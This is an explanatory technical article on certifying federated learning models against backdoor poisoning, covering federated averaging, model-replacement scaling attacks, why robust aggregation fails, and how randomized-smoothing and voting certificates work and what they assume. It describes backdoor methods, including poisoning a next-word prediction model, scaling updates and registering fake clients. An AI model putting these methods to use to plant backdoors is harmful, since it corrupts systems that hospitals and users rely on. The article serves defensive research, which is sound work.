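# Certifiably robust federated learning against backdoor attacks: what certification guarantees and what it leaves open

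## Federated learning, backdoors and the idea of a certificate

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model to a central server. The server then combines the changes. It never sees the data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. An attacker who controls a client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input carries a particular feature, while the model behaves normally on all other inputs.

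Most defences try to detect or weaken the malicious contribution. A smaller group of methods produces a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that a given prediction would be the same with or without any attack within a stated limit. The usefulness of these proofs depends heavily on the limit and on how many predictions they cover.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced federated learning at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful training data but private. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) that Google has since used it to train models for next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart reply, and that Apple has used it for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. They also mention systems that train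 on the medical records of several hospitals and on the fraud data of several banks.

The appeal of federated learning is clearest in medicine, where the total number of patients may be large but their records are spread across many health systems that cannot easily pool them (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a network run by Apheris that connects several hospitals and covers more than 50,000 patients. In another Apheris network, nine pharmaceutical companies train structural biology models together. These are the companies' own figures.

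### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client runs ordinary training on its own examples, often several passes over them, and ends up with a slightly different model. It returns the difference between its model and the one it received, which is its update. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the current model:

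$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,(w_i - w_t), \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $w_t$ is the model's parameters at round $t$, $w_i$ is client $i$'s version after local training, $n_i$ is the number of examples that client $i$ holds, and $n$ is the total across the $N$ clients. The weights $p_i$ add up to one, and a client with more data gets a larger weight.

Suppose 20 clients hold 500 images each, so each client's update has a weight of 1/20, or 0.05. One of the model's parameters is currently 0.40. After local training, ten clients have it at 0.50 and ten have it at 0.34, so their updates are +0.10 and −0.06. The average update is 0.02, and the new value is 0.42. The server does this for every parameter, and there may be millions of them.

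Honest clients normally send updates that disagree, because one person's photos or one hospital's patients do not represent the whole population. Client datasets that differ in this way are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining property of federated learning. The disagreement also makes an attacker's update harder to spot.

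### How a backdoor gets through the average

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) worked out the basic attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. One example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but classifies other images correctly. The green paint is the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor, and "bird" is the target label. A trigger can also be artificial, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. The malicious client labels its triggered images as birds and trains on them together with correctly labelled ordinary images, so that its model learns the backdoor without losing accuracy on other images.

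If the client then sends its update like everyone else, little happens. Call the attacker's finished model $X$. With 20 equal clients, averaging keeps only a twentieth of the change from $w_t$ to $X$, and the honest clients' training in later rounds erodes what remains. So the client multiplies its update by some factor $\gamma$ before sending it. Late in training the other 19 updates roughly cancel out, which leaves

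$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t + \frac{\gamma}{20}\,(X - w_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the shared model moves 5% of the way to the attacker's model, with $\gamma = 10$ it moves halfway, and with $\gamma = 20$ it becomes the attacker's model. In the last case, called model replacement, averaging does not dilute the backdoor because the client has already multiplied its update by the number that the server divides by. A client with a larger weight needs a smaller factor. For example, a client that holds a tenth of all the examples can replace the model completely with a factor of 10.

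An attacker does not need to replace the shared model completely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller scaling factors still gave good results for the backdoor. In their image experiment, ten of 100 clients took part in each round. A single malicious client acting in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate on triggered images to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The success rate declined over the following rounds. In a next-word prediction task with about 80,000 clients, eight malicious ones were enough to make the model complete the trigger sentences with the attacker's word half the time.

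How likely this is in a deployed system is somewhat disputed. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than slower poisoning over many rounds, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade. Some systems have also changed. In the newest version of Google's keyboard training, which Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data and the server does the training inside protected hardware. A compromised phone therefore has no update to scale up, though it could presumably still upload mislabelled examples. In the hospital network that Deutsche Telekom describes, each site still trains locally and sends out its parameters.

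### Why filtering out suspicious updates does not settle the matter

Scaling makes the attacker's update stand out. To move the parameter in the example above from 0.40 to 0.60, the attacker has to send an update of 4.0, while the honest updates are 0.10 and −0.06. An obvious response is to replace the plain average with a rule that resists outliers, which is called robust aggregation.

Several such rules are in common use. Norm clipping, which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) presents as a defence against model replacement, shrinks any update whose length exceeds a set maximum. Krum keeps only the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, and the median takes the middle value.

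All of them face practical problems first. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the combined update but not the individual ones, so the server cannot filter them. Where the server can see individual updates, non-IID data makes the honest ones vary so widely that a strict rule rejects unusual but honest clients and a lenient rule accepts careful attackers. Krum's analysis assumes that clients' data are alike, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call explicitly false for federated learning. They found that Krum made their attack stronger. Krum keeps one update instead of averaging, so an attacker whose update is selected controls the whole round.

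A deeper problem is that these rules bound the model's parameters, not its predictions. With a minority of malicious clients, the median of each parameter always stays within the range of the honest values. But the attacker can still shift every parameter slightly within that range, and the small shifts add up. A shift of 0.001 in each of 2.7 million parameters, the size of the image model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, moves the model a total distance of about 1.6. The rule doesn't limit how much a shift of that size can change the model's prediction for a particular photo of a green car. Clipping has the same limitation. If no update may be longer than $M$, one client in 20 can provably move the model by at most $M/20$ per round, but this doesn't limit the effect on any prediction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that such rules aim at "*convergence* (but not integrity)".

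Attackers who know the rule have exploited the gap. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences on an image classifier with 20 clients, adapting the attack to each defence. A single malicious client caused 97% of triggered images to receive the target label under Krum and 90% under norm clipping. Two malicious clients reached over 99% against a rule that averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the group averages. The most resistant defence failed against four. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 76% and 88% in these runs, compared with 83% for an attacked model with no defence, so checking ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

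The attacker in that test saw all the honest updates before it sent its own. Few real attackers could do this, and Fenaux and colleagues chose it as a worst case. They did not test the trimmed mean, but it relies on the same kind of bound as the median. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *FAROS* that robust aggregation cannot completely remove a stealthy backdoor's effect.

Fenaux and colleagues also built a combined defence that none of their attacks defeated. It may well be a good one, but the evidence for it is that particular attacks failed, and the defences it outperformed once had similar evidence. Research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly at prediction time to fool a trained model, went through the same cycle, in which defences looked strong until somebody designed a better attack. Researchers turned to certificates to escape that cycle.

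### A certificate compares two models

Imagine running the whole federated training twice from the same start. In one run every client is honest, and the result is the clean model. In the other run the attacker does something within the stated limit, and the result is the attacked model. Then give both models the same input. A certificate for that input is a proof that the two predictions agree, whichever attack inside the limit the attacker chose. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, the first work to certify federated models against backdoors in general, write the condition as

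$$h_s(\mathcal{M}(D'); x) = h_s(\mathcal{M}(D); x)$$

where $D$ is the clean data of all clients, $D'$ is the same data with the backdoored examples in place, $\mathcal{M}$ is the training procedure, and $h_s$ is the label that the model finally gives to the input $x$.

Nobody trains the clean model. The server has one model and does not know whether an attacker has tampered with it. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that this model is already backdoored, and derive a condition under which its prediction must match what the clean model would have given.

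A certificate guarantees agreement with the clean model, even when that model is wrong. If the clean model mistakes a truck for a car, a certificate may well cover that mistake. Each certificate also applies to only one input, so a certificate for a photo of a red car has no bearing on green cars. For a photo of a green car, a certificate means that the possibly backdoored model gives the label that an honest training run would have produced, so the trigger has gained the attacker nothing on that photo. There is no guarantee if the attack exceeds the assumed limit. That limit may restrict how many clients are malicious or how far they alter their examples, and the choice between these changes the meaning of the result a good deal.

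### Why a large lead in votes survives a small shift

To prove agreement, we need to know how much a prediction can change when something it depends on changes slightly. This is infeasible to calculate directly for a large neural network. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing how the prediction is made. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form, for adversarial examples rather than poisoned training.

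To get a smoothed prediction for a photo, we might make 1,000 copies, add different random noise to the pixels of each, and run the network on all of them. If the network labels 900 copies "car" and 100 "bird", the smoothed prediction is the majority label, "car".

If an attacker alters the photo slightly before the noise is added, the noisy copies scatter around a slightly different centre. When this shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds of copies overlap almost entirely, and nearly every image that one could produce is about as likely in the other. The network has not changed, so it labels each of those images as before. A small shift therefore cannot raise the share of "bird" images from a tenth to more than half, which it would have to do to overturn the majority of 900.

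The worst case has an exact formula. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ the size of the shift, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share of "car" votes after the shift is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a shift of half a standard deviation, this gives 78%, or about 780 votes in 1,000. For a full standard deviation, it gives 61%. The lead disappears at about 1.28 standard deviations, so the prediction provably stays the same within that radius. If the count had been 520 to 480, the radius would have been only about 0.05 standard deviations.

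The formula describes the least favourable network possible, where all the "bird" images lie on the side the attacker moves towards. Any real network does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumption about how the network works inside. With more than two labels, if the winner has share $p_A$ and the runner-up has share $p_B$, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

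A count of 900 in 1,000 is only a sample, so the true share might be lower. Allowing for this at 99.9% confidence lowers the share to about 0.87 and the radius to about 1.1 standard deviations. The certificate therefore has a small, stated chance of being wrong. More copies give a tighter bound, and Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000. When the top label's lead is too small to trust, the procedure abstains and returns no label. In their tests on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, prediction abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

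In federated learning, the attacker alters the model rather than the photo, so Xie and colleagues add noise to the model's parameters. Other methods take a vote among separately trained models. In both cases, a wide margin between the top two classes makes the proof possible.

### Certified accuracy and attack success rate

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds at a given limit. Suppose that out of 100 test images, 70 have a correct label and a certificate, 10 have a certificate but a wrong label, 12 have a correct label without a certificate, and the method abstains on the remaining 8. Certified accuracy is then 70%. Xie and colleagues also report a certified rate, which counts certificates whether or not the label is right and would be 80% here. The two are easy to confuse when a paper gives a number without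 defining it.

Certified accuracy means little unless the size of change it covers is also stated. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images against changes of size 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At size 3.0 they certified 12%, and the extra noise needed to cover larger changes lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy to 44%.

Attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the target label after one particular attack. It is the usual figure in work on robust aggregation, and the percentages from Fenaux and colleagues above are attack success rates. A high rate proves that a defence has failed, but a defence with a low rate may still fail against another attack, or the same attack with different settings. The rate can also be above zero when an attack fails. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report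 10% for a failed attack because a tenth of the test images really were birds, the target label.

A defender wants to know a model's accuracy under the worst attack that a given limit allows. For the same test inputs and limit, certified accuracy is a lower bound on that accuracy, and accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far is an upper bound. The gap between the two can be wide because the proof may be too cautious or the attacks too weak.

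For a backdoor, the choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of limit. The main plots in *CRFL* show certified accuracy on clean test images, and an appendix gives results for triggered images. A backdoored model is designed to behave normally on clean images, so high certified accuracy on them describes ordinary use. Only certificates for triggered inputs bear directly on whether the backdoor works.

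## Deciding what the certificate must cover

The easiest way to certify more predictions is to assume a weaker attacker. One proof might cover a single malicious client that adds a faint pattern to a few of its images, while another covers ten clients that can send the server any update. Researchers call both certified robustness to backdoors. The first proof will usually give higher certified accuracy, so we can't compare the two figures without knowing what each proof assumes.

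### What the limit counts

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a useful way to write the limit down. They work with ordinary training on one pooled dataset and give the attacker a budget of four numbers:

$$\rho = (m_p,\ \varepsilon_f,\ \varepsilon_l,\ \varepsilon_{te})$$

Here $m_p$ is the number of training examples the attacker may alter, $\varepsilon_f$ is how much the attacker may change the content of each one, $\varepsilon_l$ is how much they may change its label, and $\varepsilon_{te}$ is how much they may change the input at prediction time. A prediction is certified at $\rho$ if no attack within all four limits can change it.

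The green-car backdoor changes only labels, not images, so it fits a budget with $\varepsilon_f = 0$. An attacker who stamps a pixel pattern on images needs an $\varepsilon_f$ at least as large as the pattern. A proof that allows patterns but holds the labels fixed covers neither attack, because a standard backdoor also relabels the examples. Most certificates against poisoned data come with a single number, and the reader has to find the other three in the experimental set-up.

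Limiting the number of altered examples usually works poorly in federated learning, because one malicious client controls its whole dataset. Levine and Feizi (2020) used *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a voting method for pooled data, to certify at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, against up to nine insertions or deletions of training images. Suppose 100 clients each hold 500 of the 50,000 training images. A malicious client that replaces all its images makes 500 deletions and 500 insertions, more than 100 times the limit. It could also invent more images, since the server never sees them. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reject example-based limits for this reason in *FLCert*, a voting method for federated learning.

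Such certificates are also difficult to carry over to standard federated learning, where every client starts each round from the shared model. In the pooled setting, each group's model trains separately, so a poisoned example affects only one of them. In federated learning, one poisoned update changes the starting point for all the honest clients, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*.

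A limit on trigger size has the same weakness as a limit on examples. The certified radius in *CRFL* bounds how far the backdoor moves each poisoned example, for a given number of malicious clients, share of poisoned examples and scaling factor. The federated system does not force malicious clients to respect any of these values.

A limit on the number of poisoned examples makes sense when the clients are honest but some of their records have been tampered with. For example, a hospital might train exactly as instructed on scans that include a tampered batch from an outside clinic. The hospital can then estimate how many scans are bad. If the attacker controls the client itself, the natural limit is on the number of malicious clients, which covers anything they do with their data.

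### What a malicious client may do, and when

A client whose attacker can only alter its data still runs the official training program, but a client that the attacker fully controls can skip training and send any update. Cao and colleagues note that the full-control attacker can imitate any data attack by sending the update that the altered data would have produced. A certificate against arbitrary updates therefore covers both kinds of attacker. An attacker limited to altering data can't imitate every full-control attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a critique of how researchers study these attacks, gives the example of a model component that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no dataset can produce a gradient of 7, but a client that writes its own update can send one.

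The attacker in *CRFL* is somewhere in between. Each malicious client trains as instructed on a dataset with some backdoored examples, puts a fixed number of them in every batch, and multiplies the resulting update by a fixed factor. Cao and colleagues object that a single malicious client could get past the guarantee by attacking in some other way. They were promoting a rival method, but I think they are right about the guarantee's scope. The proof is valid for the attack it describes, but it doesn't cover updates that the attacker writes directly.

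*CRFL* also assumes that all the malicious clients attack once, in the same round, and train honestly before and after it. The honest rounds after the attack help the proof by shrinking the gap between the attacked model and the clean one. Xie and colleagues sketch an extension to attacks that recur at a fixed interval, but the theorem doesn't cover a client that poisons every round it joins.

For a system that trains over many rounds, the certificate should cover malicious clients that take part throughout. Repeated attacks are possible even when the server picks clients at random. If it picks 10% of them each round, a particular client can expect about ten selections over 100 rounds, and its chance of at least one is above 99.99%. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises attack papers that let malicious clients take part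 whenever the attacker wants. The same client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection in five given rounds in a row, but an attacker does not need consecutive rounds.

Random selection also makes it important to know whether a limit on malicious clients applies per round or in total. Chen and colleagues consider a system that selects ten of its 100 clients each round. They calculate that 71 of the 100 would have to be malicious for an attacker to control at least four of the ten with 99% probability. A limit of four malicious clients per round can therefore allow far more malicious clients overall than a limit of four in total. The certified security level counts all the malicious clients in the system.

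### Whom the proof trusts

Parameter smoothing, voting and differential privacy all assume an honest server when they certify a federated model. With parameter smoothing, the server clips the model and adds the noise. With voting, it assigns clients to groups, runs the training for each group and counts the votes. In the usual client-level form of differential privacy, it clips the updates and adds noise to their sum. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent voting method, states the assumption explicitly, as do Xie and colleagues in their privacy paper.

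If the server skipped the noise or invented votes, the certificates would look the same but guarantee nothing. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists inspecting and altering the shared model's parameters among the things a malicious server can do, so such a server could also write a backdoor directly into the finished model. Anybody who can replace the model after training could do the same.

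There is a limit to how many malicious clients it is worth certifying against. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls more than a tenth of an app's users is most plausibly an insider at the company that makes the app, and could probably control the server as well. No certificate of this kind would help against an attacker who controls the server.

### Clean and triggered inputs need separate certificates

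A certificate applies to one input only, so a certificate for a plain photo doesn't carry over to the same photo with a trigger. Suppose the system takes a vote among 20 group models, each trained by a separate group of clients, and four of the groups contain one malicious client each. On a plain photo of a car, all 20 models vote "car". Nine malicious clients could change at most nine of those votes, so the prediction is certified against nine malicious clients. When the attacker adds the trigger, it confuses some of the honest models, and nine of the 16 vote "car" while seven vote "bird". The four backdoored models also vote "bird", which wins by 11 to 9. The attack succeeds with only four malicious clients, even though the plain photo's certificate for nine is correct.

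A deployed system counts the votes on each photo it receives, and the certificate applies to that photo whether or not it contains a trigger, so the system doesn't need to detect triggers. Testing before deployment is harder because the tester has to choose which triggers to use. Cao and colleagues compute certified accuracy for backdoors on test images with a trigger embedded, which is the right approach, but the resulting percentage describes only the triggers in the test.

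Rose and Oprea's fourth number, $\varepsilon_{te}$, offers a way around this. Their certificate can compare the clean model's answer on the plain photo with the attacked model's answer on any altered version within $\varepsilon_{te}$, so one certificate covers every trigger up to that size. They get this by adding noise to the test photo as well as the training data. They developed the method for pooled data, where the attacker alters a limited number of examples, so it doesn't directly cover a malicious client.

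### Certificates against altered test inputs alone

Many papers use the same vocabulary for a different guarantee. The certificates of Cohen and colleagues, which the previous section used to explain randomized smoothing, take the trained model as given and bound how far an attacker can alter an input before the label changes. Levine and Feizi explain that such a certificate is a distance from the input to the model's decision boundary, whereas a poisoning certificate is a number of changes to the training set.

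A test-input certificate applies to the model as trained, including any backdoor. It can still rule out the effect of a very small trigger. If the model labels a plain photo "car" and the certificate covers changes up to size 0.5, a trigger smaller than 0.5 cannot change the label to "bird". Real triggers are usually much larger. Switching a three-by-three-pixel patch from black to white is a change of about 5.2 on the scale Cohen and colleagues used, well beyond the sizes they could certify for most ImageNet images.

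This kind of certificate does not protect against the green-car backdoor. The attacker doesn't alter the photo, since the car really is green, and the backdoored model may label it "bird" with a large certified radius. The two guarantees differ in what varies in the proof, which for a backdoor certificate must include the training data or the clients.

### Which model the votes come from

The defender has only the deployed system, which may already be backdoored. But Cao and colleagues define the certified security level from the clean system's votes, and Nakada and colleagues measure the vote margin with only honest clients present, so these certificates may seem unusable in practice.

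The comparison between the clean and the attacked system works in both directions. Suppose the 20 group models in the deployed system vote 14 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 2 for "bird", and at most four clients are malicious. Each client belongs to one group, so at most four models differ from the ones that honest training would have produced. We don't know which ones, but replacing them with their honest versions would at worst move four votes from "car" to "truck". "Car" would still win 10 to 8, so the clean system would also have answered "car". With five malicious clients, the worst case is a 9 to 9 tie, and the answer would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

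This argument depends only on the number of groups in which the two systems can differ, which is the same whichever system we start from. The first set of votes therefore need not come from the attacked system. Levine and Feizi's theorem is symmetric in the same way, because it depends on the number of examples that are in only one of the two training sets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the theorem for any training set and any other nearby one, without calling either clean. Differential privacy is also symmetric, since its definition applies to any two neighbouring datasets in either order.

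The symmetry holds under two conditions. First, the limit has to count a change the same way in both directions. If an attacker can only add examples, getting from the attacked dataset back to the clean one means removing them, so the proof has to cover removal too. Second, a group without a malicious client has to end up with the same model in both runs. Levine and Feizi, and Cao and colleagues, ensure this by fixing the random seeds.

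The two readings, however, can give quite different numbers. Votes from a clean test run predict how accurate the system will stay if $m$ clients turn malicious later. Votes from the deployed system show which of its current predictions we can trust. An attack by $m$ clients can cut the lead by $2m$ votes, and a certificate for $m$ clients needs a remaining lead of at least $2m$ (ignoring ties). To keep its certificate during the worst attack, a prediction therefore needs a lead of about $4m$ in the clean system. With 20 group models and four malicious clients, that means 18 votes to 2. Published certified accuracy, measured without attackers, can therefore overstate the share of live predictions that will have a certificate during an attack.

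### How many malicious clients to plan for

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that papers on attacks that lower overall accuracy, and on defences against them, commonly assumed that a very large share of clients, 20% to 50%, were malicious. Google's keyboard then had about a billion installations, so 25% would have meant 250 million phones. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, the researchers proposed ceilings of 0.1% of clients if the attacker only alters data and 0.01% if it sends arbitrary updates, which requires breaking into the devices.

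Their reasoning is about cost. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of infected phones, or build one. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and Android's integrity checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. They add that the attacker could probably earn more from stolen logins or advertising fraud.

The ceilings come from surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of infected phones, and two of the four researchers worked at Google. They are also less reassuring for backdoors than they look, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues used only eight malicious clients, 0.01% of the total, in their next-word experiment.

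More recent estimates are higher. Chen and colleagues assume that 1% to 10% of clients are malicious and that the server selects clients at random. They took the range from earlier backdoor papers and ran their tests with 100 clients. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, agree that directing 200,000 infected phones from one place is impractical, but they describe malware that poisons updates on each phone independently, so there is no communication to detect. The scenario is hypothetical, although they cite real malware that has worked similarly.

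| Estimate | Share of clients | Number in a system of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, arbitrary updates | up to 0.01% | 100 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, altered data only | up to 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 10% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Mouri and colleagues, share that earlier attacks typically needed | about 20% | 200,000 |

These estimates differ by a factor of up to 1,000 even without the last row, so I would not rely on any of the percentages. An attacker's costs depend on the number of phones. A thousand phones at $25 each cost $25,000, before other expenses, and would make up 0.0001% of a billion users but 1% of a service with 100,000. I would instead estimate how many clients an attacker could afford and compare that with the certified security level, which is also a number of clients.

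The estimate should not depend on how the attacker behaves. Chen and colleagues also assume that careful attackers never scale up their updates, because scaling visibly lowered ordinary accuracy in their tests. That may be a fair guess about many attackers, but a defender cannot enforce it. Few systems have other protection. Seven of the nine industrial federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed offered no defence against poisoning.

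Networks of organisations, by contrast, have at most about 100 clients, all of which usually take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider arbitrary updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That seems reasonable, but in a network of nine companies, one compromised member makes up 11% of the clients. The certificate for such a network should therefore cover at least one malicious client.

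### The price of a fake client

All the cost estimates above assume that the attacker needs real devices. *MPAF* (2022) argues that it doesn't, because free emulator software lets one computer run many simulated Android phones, each of which can register as a client. The attacker controls these phones completely and has no anti-malware software to evade. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also rates fake clients as cheaper and easier than compromised ones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) adds that the attacker doesn't need genuine clients' data or updates, because the server also sends the current shared model to the fake clients.

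Whether this works depends on how the service checks new clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can stop mass fake registration, and say that a provider who can't should fix that before using federated learning. Mouri and colleagues expect verification to catch many fake clients. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-run service, but they concern its registration system, which the certificate doesn't cover.

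The proof also has to cover clients that the attacker adds, not just existing ones that turn malicious. In the version of Cao and colleagues' method that puts each client in exactly one group, the server chooses the group from the client's permanent user ID, so a new fake client affects only its own group and doesn't move any honest client. If the server reshuffled everyone whenever somebody joined, one fake client could change every group's model.

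A defender can make fake clients harder to create, for example by accepting only one account per verified device. Without such a control, one laptop might register thousands of clients, and a certified security level of 50 or 100 would offer very little protection.

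## Certifying by clipping the model and adding noise

CRFL, the method of Xie and colleagues, trains a single shared model with ordinary federated averaging. Clients train as usual, and in every round the server limits the size of the averaged model and adds random noise to it. After training, CRFL uses parameter smoothing, in which many noisy copies of the model vote on each input.

The vote gives each input a certified radius for the trigger, but this radius holds only for the one-round attack that CRFL considers. The published radii also rest on assumptions that the experiments do not fully meet.

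### What the server does in training and testing

After averaging the updates of round $t$, the server computes

$$\tilde w_t = \frac{w_t}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert w_t\rVert/\rho_t\right)} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $w_t$ is the averaged model and $\lVert w_t\rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. If the model is longer than the limit $\rho_t$, the server scales it down to that length. The server then adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends the result to the clients. In the last round, it clips the model but adds no noise.

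The experiments on MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, use logistic regression, a very simple classifier with one weight for each combination of pixel and label, 7,840 in all. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise has a total length of about 0.89. The clipping limit rises slowly during training and is 3 in round 10, when the attack takes place.

The server makes 1,000 copies of the finished model and adds fresh noise to each. It classifies every image with these same copies by counting the labels they output. Suppose 759 copies output "7", 41 output "1", and the rest are spread over other digits. The server allows for a sampling error of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2M}$, where $M$ is the number of copies and $\alpha = 0.001$ is the accepted chance of a mistake. This error is 0.059, so the true share of "7" is at least 0.70 and the true share of "1" is at most 0.10. If the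 two bounds overlapped, the server would abstain.

The printed formula uses $N$, the number of clients, instead of the correct $M$. With 20 clients, using $N$ would give a margin of 0.42 and make every radius far too small. The upper bound also has to hold for all nine other digits at once, not only for the one that came second in the sample. Splitting the error probability among the ten digits ensures this and raises the margin only to 0.068.

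### How far one attack round moves the model

The clean and attacked runs are identical until the attack round, so both start that round with the same model. The honest clients also send the same updates in both runs, so the difference between the two resulting models comes only from the malicious client.

That client trains on batches in which a share $f$ of the examples carries the trigger. The trigger alters the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. Let $L$ be the most the gradient for one example can change per unit of change in the example. A trigger of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ then changes the gradient of a batch by at most $fL\lVert\delta\rVert$.

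Each local step adds a little more difference between the clean and attacked versions of the client's model. If the loss function is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys for training to fall into, later steps do not amplify the difference that earlier steps left. The gap therefore grows in proportion to the number of local steps $\tau$ and the learning rate $\eta$. The client multiplies its update by $\gamma$, and the server's average gives it the weight $p$. For one malicious client, the gap between the shared models $w$ (clean) and $w'$ (attacked) is at most

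$$\lVert w - w'\rVert \le 2\,p\,\gamma\,\eta\,\tau\,f\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

With $R$ malicious clients that use the same settings, the bound is $R$ times as large.

The MNIST experiment has 20 clients, so $p = 0.05$. The attacker scales its update by 10, trains for 30 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and poisons 5% of each batch. For logistic regression, Xie and colleagues derive $L = \sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$, which is 4.12 at $\rho = 3$. Their trigger has length 0.1. With these values, the attack moves the shared model by at most 0.0006, about 6% of the noise's standard deviation.

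### How later rounds act on the gap

The noise turns each model into a distribution of possible models around a centre. The proof measures how different the two models' distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. In the MNIST example, the divergence is 0.0019 after the attack round.

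From then on every client trains honestly, so both clouds go through the same procedure. No procedure can make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence cannot grow. Clipping and noise can also reduce it. After clipping, any two models are at most $2\rho$ apart. When the server adds noise to them, the resulting clouds overlap by at least $2 - 2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A model that falls in the overlap could have come from either run, and the rest of training cannot distinguish them. Each later round therefore multiplies the divergence by at most

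$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

This factor is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the clipping limit, and drops well below 1 when the noise is large, which makes the attack fade quickly.

### How the vote lead becomes a radius

In the example, the possibly attacked model gives "7" a share of 0.7, "1" a share of 0.1 and the other digits 0.2. The clean model could answer differently only if its own vote were at least tied. Of all the splits in which the top two labels tie, the one with the smallest divergence from 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 gives each of them about 0.36 and the others 0.27. Its divergence is

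$$-\ln\!\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the winner and the runner-up. For 0.7 and 0.1 this is 0.316. Sorting models by the label they give cannot increase the divergence, so the clouds themselves would have to be at least 0.316 apart for the answer to change. The attack above produced 0.0019.

Setting the two quantities equal and solving for the trigger's length gives the certified radius. For malicious clients that all use the same settings, the theorem becomes

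$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,\eta\,\tau\,f\,L}\ \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}{2\,\prod_{t}\left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

The product runs over the rounds after the attack. At the MNIST settings it is effectively 1, and the radius is about 1.29. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, and turning two is a change of length 1.41. The certificate would therefore cover a trigger of one white pixel but not two.

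The radius falls in proportion to the number of malicious clients and to their scaling factor. Xie and colleagues also tested a stronger attack in which two malicious clients each used a scaling factor of 100. The radius is then about 0.064, smaller than the trigger of 0.1. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the margin of error would limit the radius to 0.099, so no image could be certified against that attack.

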